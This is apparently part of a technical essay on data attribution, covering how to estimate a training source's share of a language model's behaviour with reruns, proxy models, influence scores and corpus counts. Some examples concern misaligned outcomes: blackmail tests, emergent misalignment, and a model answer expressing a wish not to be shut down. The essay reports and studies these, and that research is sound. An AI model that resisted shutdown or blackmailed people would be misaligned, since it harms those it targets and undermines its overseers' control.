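### What a partial rerun leaves out

A partial rerun may understate the source's effect over the whole of training, because earlier batches still contain the source. It may also overstate the effect, since a model that misses a fact in one batch can learn it from the next, and a large difference at one checkpoint may disappear by the end.

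For a broad tendency, even the direction is uncertain. Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs had different effects early and late in training, and a rerun near the beginning or the end would capture only one of them. A blackmail test is also of little use on a model that has barely begun pretraining, so a developer would have to start from a late checkpoint, finish the run and then post-train both models. That takes far less compute than a full ablation, but it measures only the share due to late exposure.

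### Do small models respond like large ones?

Proxy models go through all of training, so they avoid these problems with timing. They are also much cheaper. Training a language model takes computing roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Developers usually increase both together, so a model a tenth of the size needs about a hundredth of the computing. If cost followed computing exactly, a one-tenth-size version of Tice and colleagues' $35,000 run would cost about $350. Training ten seeds with the source and ten without it would cost about $7,000.

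Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large models alike. They used ten training sets, six from single collections such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers, and four from methods that select text to improve or worsen a model's performance. They trained models of several sizes, from 40 million to 760 million parameters, on each set and measured each model's *loss* on six test sets. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text.

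They then checked how well the small models' losses predicted those of the largest models across the ten training sets. They measured this with R², the proportion of the variation in the large models' losses that a straight-line prediction accounts for. With small models of 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less computing, R² was at least 0.97 on four of the six test sets, 0.89 on the Pile, a mixed text collection, and 0.65 on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. (The paper's appendix describes these models as somewhat larger, with 85 times less computing.) With models that took 370 times less computing, R² fell to 0.74 on the Pile and 0.46 on SQuAD but stayed at 0.96 or above on three of the other four.

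Small and large models can agree on average but disagree on single items. They agreed closely on the great majority of examples in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, but often did not on SQuAD. A small proxy model is therefore less reliable for explaining one answer than for estimating an average over a whole test.

Khaddaj and colleagues also found that a small proxy model can be informative even when it chooses answers no better than chance. On HellaSwag and one other test, the losses of such models still tracked those of the large models. This matters because, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out, models score above chance on some benchmarks only after training with a lot of compute. If a proxy can't yet do a task, researchers should record the probabilities it gives to the answers.

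### A high correlation is not the same share

Even a perfect correlation between small and large models doesn't mean that a source has the same share in both. Suppose that the large model's rate of misbehaviour is always *a* + *bs*, where *s* is the proxy's rate on the same training text. If removing the source lowers the proxy's rate from *s*₁ to *s*₀, the source's share in the large model is

*b*(*s*₁ − *s*₀) / (*a* + *bs*₁)

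This equals the proxy's share, (*s*₁ − *s*₀)/*s*₁, only if *a* is zero. Suppose the large model always misbehaves 20 percentage points less often than the proxy. If removing a source takes the proxy from 40% to 30%, it takes the large model from 20% to 10%. The two models' rates are perfectly correlated, but the source's share is 25% in the proxy and 50% in the large model. Guessing can easily produce such a gap, because a small model guesses more often, which inflates its score on a two-option test.

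The ten training sets also differed from each other far more than a corpus differs from a copy with one source removed. Models trained only on scientific papers are worse at predicting ordinary web pages at every size, which is not very surprising. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared corpora that were often much more alike, and its results are less reassuring. It used 23 versions of training data. Six of them each left one domain out of the Pile, and these are the most relevant to estimating a source's share.

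In one study, conclusions from small models depended heavily on the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. One comparison used models of 125 million parameters, trained either on a web corpus or on a version of it that had repeated text removed more strictly. The original corpus was better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one.

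A single training step shows how this can happen. Let η be the learning rate, *g* the direction in which the loss on the training text rises fastest, and *g*ₜ the same for the test text. The test loss then changes by approximately

−η *g*ₜ·*g* + (η²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*

where *H* describes how the test loss curves. The first term measures how far learning the training text helps with the test text. The second is a correction for curvature, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Doubling η doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so a corpus that looks better at a low rate can look worse at a higher one.

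Wang and colleagues ranked the 23 corpora using small models and compared that ranking with one from larger models, which had up to 1 billion parameters and the best settings they could find for each corpus. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when they trained the small models at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower rates. They recommend a rate 10 to 100 times lower than the standard one.

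This remedy suits a developer choosing between corpora better than one trying to explain a behaviour. It ranks the corpora correctly, but estimating how much of a behaviour comes from one of them requires the sizes of the effects. Small models trained at a very low learning rate also learn little, so they may never show the behaviour. The larger models used settings tuned to each corpus, so the results show what a developer could achieve with each one. Explaining a finished model requires a counterfactual that keeps the model's actual settings. To explain a behaviour, it seems better to train the small models at several ordinary learning rates and distrust any effect that changes direction between them.

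### Effects that grow or shrink with size

Some effects change steadily as models get larger. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with and without medical text. For each filtered model, they worked out how little training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The difference in compute grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of about 30, and removing individual tokens by a factor of more than 7,000. A small proxy would have made the filter look much less effective than it was in the largest model. The smaller models were also too weak to give any useful signal on medical exam questions.

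*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found the opposite pattern for low-quality text. Filters that improve small models can lose their advantage as compute grows, because sufficiently large models cope well with junk and can even learn something from it. The experiments measured general performance when data is scarce, so they don't conflict with those of Rathi and Radford. A large model that copes well with junk still can't easily work out medical facts that are missing from its training text. Estimates from a small proxy model would therefore tend to understate how much of a large model's medical knowledge comes from medical text, and to overstate how much junk harms its general performance.

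It isn't clear which pattern misaligned behaviour follows. Larger models might be better at distinguishing fiction about AI from instructions for how to act, which would reduce the share due to fiction. They might also be better at recognising that a test resembles such a story, which would increase it. Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models are proxies for the leading assistants, so the share in those assistants could be higher or lower than the 31% they found.

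### Artificial worlds

Researchers can vary a source much more freely if they invent the language as well as the corpus. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* does this to study emergent misalignment. In its artificial world, each "idea" can appear as any of several short strings of tokens, much as people phrase a thought in different ways. A domain determines which ideas tend to follow one another, and a task is a rule for choosing ideas from a sequence. Every task has two valid answers, one aligned and one misaligned. In one task, the aligned answer is the last idea in the sequence and the misaligned answer is the first.

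The researchers trained four copies of a small model, GPT-2, from scratch, with misaligned answers making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the pretraining examples. They then trained each copy to give aligned answers throughout, followed by eight training steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. Finally, they measured how often each copy gave misaligned answers everywhere else.

After narrow training on the easy first-or-last task, the rate elsewhere was 15% to 18% for every mixture. After training on the hard task, which required the model to sort ideas into two hidden groups, the rate elsewhere ranged from about 7% to about 15%, rising with the misaligned proportion. Reducing that proportion from 100% to 32.5% would therefore remove about half of the spread for the hard task and almost none for the easy one. These proportional reductions are generalised impact fractions. Calculating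 the attributable fraction would require a fifth model with no misaligned examples, which the researchers did not train.

The contrast between the tasks is more convincing than either result alone, because the same four pretrained models produced both. If pretraining on more misaligned answers had made the models generally more likely to give them, the rate should have risen on the easy task too. But the experiment has only one task of each kind, and the two differ in more than difficulty. Also, the pretraining data in the 100% condition contained no aligned answers, which is true of almost no real corpus.

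Nothing in this world is harmful, either, since "misaligned" is only a label for one of two equally good answers. The best reason to take the setup seriously is that it reproduces a pattern the researchers also found in real assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In both, misalignment spread more readily to the same task in a new domain than to a new task in the same domain. The researchers did not check whether the pretraining result holds in natural language, which would require many large training runs, and they call this an open question.

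### Choosing an experiment

A partial rerun suits narrow outcomes, such as a particular fact or false claim, when the relevant documents are easy to find and the developer has kept the checkpoints. The developer should intervene at several points in training and always include unaltered reruns. For broad tendencies, the developer should use proxy models that go through both pretraining and post-training, because Li and colleagues' experiments with forum text show that a source's effect can reverse between the two. An artificial world can help show which features of a corpus are worth testing, but it can't show how much any real source contributes. Someone who has only the finished model could instead train it to unlearn the source, though this doesn't reproduce a model never trained on it.

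The proxies should usually keep the source at its original proportion of the corpus. A proxy trained on a tenth of the text is then trained on a tenth as many documents from the source. That may not matter for a genre with millions of documents, but a fact that appears in twenty documents would appear in only about two, and the proxy might not learn it. For rare facts, it makes more sense to keep the number of documents the same, even though this exaggerates their proportion.

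The direction of an effect can reasonably be carried over to a large model if it is the same in proxies of several sizes, with different seeds and learning rates. Carrying over the share itself requires more:

- The proxies show the behaviour clearly more often than guessing would produce.
- The share is about the same at three or more sizes, the largest having at least ten times as many parameters as the smallest.
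- The test, the replacement text and the post-training match those of the large model.

These thresholds are a matter of judgement, because published comparisons measure loss or the ranking of corpora, and none checks whether shares agree across model sizes. If the share rises or falls steadily with size, a developer can extend the trend to the large model, but should call the result a forecast and give a wide range. A developer who has run a full ablation, even of a different source, can check how well proxies would have predicted its result.

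## Estimating the share from influence scores

Adding up the influence scores of a source's documents gives an estimate of the source's effect. Unlike ablations, partial reruns and proxy models, this method doesn't require a second model. But the scores are often so unreliable that the sum can't be trusted without checking it against actual retraining.

### From one document's weight to a score

Suppose that a corpus has N documents and that training finds the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, J(θ). Now give document *j* a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1. The best parameters then depend on ε, and θ(ε) minimises

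J(θ) + (ε/N) L_j(θ)

where L_j is the loss on document *j*. At a minimum, the gradient (the slope in every direction) is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/N) ∇L_j(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H·(dθ/dε) + (1/N) ∇L_j = 0, so dθ/dε = −(1/N) H⁻¹∇L_j

H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives that describes how J curves. If *f* measures the behaviour, the chain rule gives

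df/dε = −(1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L_j

This slope is the document's influence score. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) gives essentially the same derivation with a different scaling.

The gradient ∇L_j shows how strongly and in which direction training on the document pushes each parameter. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts that push into a movement. The same push moves the parameters much further where the average loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply, because steep curvature means that moving them would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. ∇f shows which movements make the behaviour more common. A document gets a high score if training on it moves the parameters in one of those directions.

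Extending this slope to ε = −1 predicts that deleting the document will lower *f* by its score. For example, suppose a model with a single parameter predicts ten numbers with one guess, and its loss is half the squared error, so training sets the guess to their average. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, that number's score is (14 − 5)/10, or 0.9. Removing it actually lowers the average from 5 to 4, so the score is 10% too low.

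### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. Before 2023, researchers had calculated influence scores only for models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion.

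One of Anthropic's examples was a model's answer expressing a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring passages shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the highest-scoring passages were about survival instincts and humanlike emotions in AIs. This is suggestive evidence that writing about AI shapes such answers. But Anthropic found that each passage contributed very little, even though a small fraction of the data made up most of the total influence. Estimating a source's share therefore requires adding up many small scores.

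The approximation that made this possible is called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or *EK-FAC*. It ignores curvature between different layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the signals coming in are independent of the gradients coming back, which lets it replace one large table with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 256 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 16 million each. It then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction.

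Computing influence scores still takes a lot of work. Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, and had to estimate over 300 billion numbers to describe the curvature. Computing the gradients was a bigger obstacle, because every document needs its own. Scoring a whole corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents. A developer could estimate the total by scaling up from such a sample, but if a few documents carry much of the influence, the estimate will depend on whether the sample includes them.

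*TrackStar* saves work by compressing the gradients. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), an early version of their capability provenance paper, used it to score 5.7 million documents. TrackStar projects the gradient for each part of the model onto random directions, leaving 256 numbers per part, and applies an approximate correction for curvature. It then rescales each compressed gradient to length one so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

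This rescaling rules out calculating shares directly. Two documents can get the same score even if one would change the model ten times as much as the other, so the sum of the scores no longer predicts a change in behaviour. Estimating a share requires either scores without this rescaling or relying entirely on calibration.

### Turning scores into a share

If *f* is the average probability of the bad answer over a set of test prompts, the estimated share is

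(sum of the scores of all documents in the source) / f(θ)

The sum should include negative scores, because they come from documents that make the behaviour less likely. Suppose a model gives the bad answer with probability 0.40 on average. Among the documents from one forum, those that raise this probability have scores totalling 0.09, and those that lower it have scores totalling −0.05. The forum's net effect is 0.04, so its share is 0.04/0.40, or 10%.

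Researchers more often score the logarithm of an answer's probability. If the summed scores predict that deleting a source would lower the log-probability by Δ, the probability would fall to e^(−Δ) of its current value, so the share is 1 − e^(−Δ). For example, a sum of 0.37 corresponds to a share of 31%. The sum estimates the logarithm of the relative risk. This conversion applies to one answer to one prompt, so a developer should convert each prompt separately and then average the probabilities.

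Open-ended behaviour is harder to score. A researcher can calculate the training data's influence on the probability of one blackmail email, but the model could have written thousands of others. Averaging over many examples helps if they resemble what the model actually writes.

The outcome also has to change smoothly, so researchers can't compute influence scores for accuracy directly. Ruis and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that influence on log-probability predicts an effect on accuracy, so they tested whether it does. When they removed high-scoring documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

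Before trusting the 10%, the developer should compare the scores with at least one real ablation. Suppose the scores predict that removing some other source would lower the bad answer's probability by 0.02, but retraining without that source lowers it by 0.05. The scores were too low by a factor of 2.5, and applying the same correction to the forum raises its share from 10% to 25%. If chance differences between runs could have put the measured fall anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, the corrected share could be from 15% to 35%.

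This correction assumes that the scores are wrong by the same factor for both sources, which is more plausible if the two are alike in size and kind. Several ablations would show whether the factor is stable. They could be run on proxy models with less compute, but the correction would then be for the proxy's scores.

If the developer has already retrained without the source, the scores aren't needed for the overall share, but they may help to divide it among the types of document in the source. For example, Tice and colleagues' filter removed fiction, news and technical writing about AI together, and misaligned choices fell by 14 percentage points. The developer could scale the removed documents' scores to add up to 14 points, then use them to estimate how much of the fall came from fiction.

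Computing influence scores for a post-trained assistant requires the further assumption that the curvature added by post-training can be ignored. Ruis and colleagues and Matlin and colleagues both assumed this when they took the documents' gradients from a base model and the test answers' gradients from its post-trained version. But post-training can reverse a source's effect, as it did with the forum text that Li and colleagues studied, and the calculation would not show this.

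### Why the sum can mislead

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a sum can hide opposing effects that cancel. The forum's net effect could also be 0.04 if every document had slightly raised the bad answer's probability. Here, though, removing only the harmful posts should lower that probability by 0.09, more than twice as much as removing the whole forum. Cancellation also magnifies relative errors. If the positive and negative totals could each be wrong by up to 20%, the net effect could be anywhere from 0.012 to 0.068, and the share from 3% to 17%.

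Something similar probably happens in real corpora. Ruis and colleagues found that code was heavily over-represented both among the documents that most helped their models with mathematical reasoning and among those that most hindered it, a pattern that a single total for code would hide.

The sum also leaves out interactions between documents. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that scores add up only because the formula is a linear approximation. The effects of real retraining may not add up. If two websites repeat the same false claim so often that either would be enough to teach it, removing only one changes little. Both therefore get low scores, and their sum is too low because removing both would eliminate the claim. The sum is too high if a model needs two documents together, such as one that links a drug to a company and another that links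 the company to a scandal, because each gets credit for the whole effect. Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among its causes, allow for interactions, but calculating them exactly would require retraining many more models.

Choi and colleagues try to reduce this group error by sorting documents into clusters and allowing for the variation within each cluster. Their estimates predicted the effects of removal better than plain sums did, but the test used a mathematical stand-in for retraining, so the improvement may not hold for a model retrained from scratch.

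Even without special interactions, the straight-line estimate becomes less accurate as the source gets larger. In the one-parameter model, if a group makes up a proportion *s* of the data, its summed score is 1 − *s* times the true change from removing it. The sum is 9.3% too low for a group the size of the text Tice and colleagues removed, and 50% too low for half the data. Dividing by 1 − *s* corrects the error in that model, but a language model's response to removing data doesn't follow such a simple curve.

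The formula also estimates something slightly different from what an ablation measures. Its derivation assumes that training reaches a single lowest point of the loss, but a neural network's loss has many low points, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the scores then describe how the trained model would respond to a change in a document's weight, and don't directly predict the result of retraining without it. A developer who plans to replace the removed documents should subtract the scores of the added documents from those of the removed ones.

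A sample that scores high partway through training can have little effect on the finished model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied *induction heads*, small components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, in models of 14 to 160 million parameters during the period of training when these components appear. When they kept the models from learning from the highest-scoring samples, up to 10% of the data, the components developed late or weakly. Leaving out random samples had almost no effect. But the altered models caught up with enough further training. The high-scoring samples would therefore account for a large share of the ability to continue patterns at an early checkpoint and almost none of it at the end.

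### Toxic documents and toxic tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of deleting documents by influence score in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and collected prompts with toxic continuations. They used EK-FAC to score every training document by its average influence on the probability of those continuations. They then removed the highest-scoring documents, retrained the model from scratch, and measured toxicity with different prompts.

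Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them lowered it by 33%, too little to show that the removed documents were its source. It also made the model much less fluent. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

Coalson and colleagues identified two main problems. High-scoring documents were often full of harmless common tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the", and a single score for a whole document can't separate an insult from the thousand ordinary words around it. They therefore scored each token, which is possible because a document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. They also subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic continuations, so text that only improved the model's English no longer scored highly.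 They then selected up to 2% of the training text, taking high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours from the documents where high-scoring tokens were most concentrated.

The full method trains the model to give these tokens a low probability. This penalty has a broader effect than deleting the tokens, because it can also suppress toxicity that came from elsewhere. In an appendix, Coalson and colleagues also tried not training the model to predict the tokens, which is much closer to deletion. The table shows how often a model with 410 million parameters produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The shares are calculated from the published rates.

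| Treatment of the training text | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Share due to the removed text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – |
| Documents with banned words replaced | 42.4% | 26% |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier replaced | 33.4% | 42% |
| Selected tokens ignored | 26% | 55% |
| Selected tokens penalised | 8.5% | Not a deletion |

The 2% of tokens therefore account for about 55% of the toxic outcomes, although the model still read them as context for later words. Using the penalised model instead would have given 85%, which mixes the effect of the text with the effect of the penalty. The researchers selected the tokens for their predicted effect on toxicity, so the tokens could come from any number of forums and genres. Assigning the 55% to particular sources would require counting where the tokens came from and retraining without those from each place.

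In the smaller model, replacing the documents flagged by the toxicity classifier lowered the rate of toxic outcomes from 56% to 30%, a better result than deleting half the corpus by influence score. This comparison favoured the classifier, because the researchers also used it to measure toxicity. Still, choosing documents with the classifier worked better than using influence scores until the researchers scored tokens instead of whole documents.

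### Mapping a corpus by topic and format

Combining scores over large groups of documents is another way to deal with noise. Matlin and colleagues used a classifier to sort a web corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 bins, such as "Literature, Customer Support". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin and calculated their average influence on four tests of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. They use the term *capability provenance* for tracing abilities to regions of the training data.

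SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, had a different pattern of influence from the other three tests. Across the 576 bins, its correlation with each of the other tests was at most 0.22. Customer-support pages about literature had the highest average influence on SocialIQA, 16 standard deviations above the mean of all bins, but their influence on the other three tests was below the mean. This may be because these pages contain a lot of dialogue.

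This result doesn't show that a large part of the model's social reasoning comes from customer support for readers. The bin holds only about 34,000 documents out of more than a billion. Academic writing on science and technology has about 44 million, so if the scores measured real effects, its documents would need on average only 1/1,300 of the influence per document to contribute as much in total. Matlin and colleagues sampled the bins equally so that they could compare rare kinds of text with common ones. To estimate shares, they would have to multiply each bin's average influence by its number of documents and by how often training repeated them. The published figures don't allow this, because a value of zero marks the average bin rather than the absence of influence.

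The researchers tested their map by *unlearning*, which means training a finished model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents. In each of the 24 topics, they made the model unlearn either the documents with the highest scores for a test or random documents from the same topic, using three random seeds. Matlin and colleagues report the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning high-scoring documents:

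| Test | Extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly picked out documents that mattered for SocialIQA. For ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, random documents mattered slightly more than the ones the scores picked out. The experiment also compared documents within a topic, so it can't confirm the ranking of the 576 bins or the size of their effects.

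Unlearning would provide only partial validation even if all four results had been positive. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues cite evidence that suppressed behaviour can return when a model trains on unrelated facts, which suggests that unlearning had hidden it rather than removed it. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge, so a fall in accuracy may overstate how much the model depended on the chosen text.

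### Comparing scores with retraining

Dai and colleagues retrained their models to study how a language model learns rules of grammar from sentences that don't contain the construction in question. They first trained five models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, and tested 15 grammatical phenomena with pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was correct. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly. They then removed the 60,000 remaining sentences with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again with the same starting parameters and order of text.

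In all five models, accuracy on all 15 phenomena fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra fall was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test pairs lowered accuracy less. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

This is the best evidence that influence scores can identify text with a real effect on a pretrained model. It doesn't show that the scores can predict the size of that effect, because Dai and colleagues rescaled them and used them only for ranking. The largest falls in accuracy tended to be in phenomena that the models had barely learned. The models averaged 31% on one of these and 55% on another, where guessing would give 50%, so it is hard to say what a share of that accuracy would mean.

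Other researchers check whether high-scoring documents contain the relevant feature. *Under the Influence* (2026) used training text with known grammatical properties and counted how often it appeared among the ten highest-scoring results. The success rate reached 86% for "there is" sentences but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model, found the reflexive examples every time, though it did worse than the best influence method on two of the four grammatical phenomena.

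Scores that fail this kind of test aren't necessarily wrong. Dai and colleagues found that sentences showing a phenomenon directly made up at most 34% of the 60,000 sentences that most influenced it. Where they could remove equal numbers of direct and indirect sentences, removing the indirect ones had more effect. A keyword search is good at finding text *about* a behaviour, which may not be the text that produces it. Benchmarks therefore disagree partly because they measure different things. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others, and finds that redundant documents make attribution less accurate.

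Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal activity, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately within each of these families and poorly between them, so two researchers could estimate quite different shares for the same source just by choosing different methods. Agreement within a family is only weak evidence that an estimate is right, because related methods can share the same error.

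### Following the training run

Some of the error comes from using only the finished model. *Trajectory-based* methods follow the training run itself. If document *z* appeared at step *s* of a run with T steps, leaving it out of that step would change the outcome by approximately

η_s ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇L_z(θ_s)

Here η is the learning rate at each step, and I is the identity matrix. The gradient on the right determines how the document changed the model's parameters when the model trained on it. Each bracket accounts for one later training step, in which curvature may shrink or amplify that change, and the term on the left converts what remains into a change in behaviour. The method estimates the document's effect in this particular training run and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

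Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the formula in such methods describes a simple optimiser, which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Developers nearly always use AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared estimates from both versions with the results of actually leaving samples out. For GPT-2 training on Wikipedia text, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with those results from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried, and from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest.

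Even the corrected version did poorly when Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters. The correlation was 0.28 at the highest learning rate and reached 0.67 only when the rate was twelve times lower. They trace most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation at each step. The error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over later steps. Pretraining combines high learning rates with hundreds of thousands of steps, so estimates for text seen early in pretraining are likely to be the least reliable. Even a good rank correlation would leave the scale of the scores uncertain.

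### Is attribution worth the cost?

Matlin and colleagues argue in their position paper that attribution should guide decisions about pretraining data. They want researchers to use influence scores to find general properties of useful or harmful text, test those properties by changing the data, and then apply them to new corpora without calculating influence again. They prefer this to simply keeping the highest-scoring documents, because a model may have nothing more to learn from text that once helped it. Their main example is IF-Guide. The failure with whole documents led Coalson and colleagues to look at dense clusters of toxic tokens, and the tokens they selected with a small model also worked for larger models.

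The argument against using influence scores is that they can take a lot of computing and still need an ablation to confirm them. A developer could instead test a suspected source directly by retraining small models, or select text with a classifier that needs little computing. Matlin and colleagues' study of four main tests used about 37,000 hours on high-end chips, nearly twice as much as one of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs. That is still much less than retraining OLMo 3 on its trillions of tokens would take, and the study covered hundreds of kinds of text at once, but the same computing time could have run many ablations with proxy models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also reports that several recent studies found only a weak correspondence between influence estimates and the effects of filtering or reweighting data in language models.

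Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if selection rules derived from attribution do not beat simpler ones, such as classifiers or perplexity filters, on new corpora with the same total compute. That total has to include the compute used to find the rules. They acknowledge that IF-Guide doesn't meet this standard, because Coalson and colleagues trained the larger models on the same text from which they had chosen the tokens. Coalson and colleagues also did not compare their method with a low-compute token classifier of the kind Rathi and Radford used. Until someone runs the full comparison, the claim that attribution should steer pretraining is a reasonable proposal with little evidence.

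The proposed test is about choosing data for future models. Whether influence scores pass or fail, the result would not show if they correctly estimate how much of an existing behaviour came from each source. To test those estimates, researchers would need to predict the effects of removing several whole sources, publish the predictions, and then retrain the model without each source in turn.

For now, a developer who already suspects a particular forum or genre should use the available compute for ablations, with proxy models if necessary. Influence scores are more useful when the developer doesn't know which part of the data to suspect. For example, they might identify a workplace drama that taught a model to blackmail people, which a keyword filter for writing about AI would miss. The developer could then remove workplace dramas from a proxy model's training data and see whether blackmail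 becomes less common.

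## Estimating the share from corpus statistics without retraining

Some developers publish their model's training text, so anyone can count what it contains and compare the counts with the model's behaviour. This comparison alone doesn't show how the model would have behaved without a given source, because nobody has removed the source and retrained the model. Researchers can estimate that by adjusting for confounders, or by finding cases where chance or an arbitrary rule decided what the model trained on.

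### What counts can predict

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a country (the subject) and its largest city (the object). A language model represents each name internally as a long list of numbers. For some relations, a single formula can turn almost any subject's list into the right object's list by multiplying it by a fixed table of numbers and adding a constant. Such a relation has a *linear representation*. The researchers measured the quality of each representation by using the formula to edit the model's internal numbers and checking how often its answer changed as intended, for example from trumpet to guitar as the instrument Miles Davis played.

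They also counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text. Counting across 2 trillion tokens took about a day on 900 processors. A relation's average count correlated strongly with the quality of its linear representation (r = 0.82). The correlation was weaker for counts of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B, nearly perfect representations appeared once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The 1-billion-parameter version needed about 4,000. These thresholds applied both early and late in training, so the count does not just reflect how long the model has trained.

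Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, found a much weaker association. On multiple-choice questions from six standard tests, they measured how much higher OLMo-7B scored the right answer than the best wrong one, after 83 billion tokens of training and again after 2,457 billion. They compared the change in this margin with how often the answer's wording appeared in a sample of the training text. Answer frequency was the strongest predictor in the analysis, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much the margin changed. The margin grew more for rarer answers, perhaps because the model had learned many of the common ones before the first measurement.

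Squaring a correlation of 0.82 gives 0.67, so frequency accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in one study and about a fiftieth in the other. Much of the gap could come from averaging. Suppose that frequency accounts for 2% of the variation among single questions and that everything else varies independently from one question to the next. Averaging over groups of 100 questions with the same frequency would shrink the other 98% to 0.98% and leave the 2% unchanged. Frequency would then account for 2/(2 + 0.98), or 67%, of the variation among the averages, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.82. The exact match is a coincidence, but the example shows that the two results need not conflict.

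The two studies also counted differently. Merullo and colleagues searched all the text their OLMo models had trained on for names that are easy to recognise. Su and colleagues searched 25.7 billion tokens, about 1% of what the model had trained on by the time of the second measurement. An answer that occurs 50 times in the full text would be missing from more than half of such samples. Su and colleagues also counted only exact wording, so they missed passages that gave the same information in other words.

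The outcomes also differ, because a linear representation is a feature of the model's internal activity and a model can answer well without one. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples, but its linear representation of that relation scored only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together in the pretraining data about 21 times on average.

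The 67% and 2% figures measure how strongly differences in frequency correlate with differences in the outcome, not a source's share of a behaviour. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, smoking would account for none of the variation in lung cancer between people but would still cause most of the cases. Similarly, a source that affected every test prompt equally would produce no variation between prompts, however much bad behaviour it caused.

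### Measuring similarity instead of counting words

Embeddings don't depend on exact wording, because passages with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) uses them to estimate the density of training text around each test question, which is high when many training passages have embeddings close to the question's.

They first checked the method by adding paraphrases and exact copies of 1,000 test questions to the text used to fine-tune a model. Density around those questions rose, and so did accuracy. They then applied the method to the pretraining corpus of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, divided into about 3.5 billion short passages. When they measured density from a passage's 1,000 nearest neighbours, the model predicted passages in denser regions better. When they measured it from a random sample of the corpus, the association was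 weak and in the opposite direction. They suggest this may be because being close to a random collection of passages doesn't make a passage similar to any particular kind of text.

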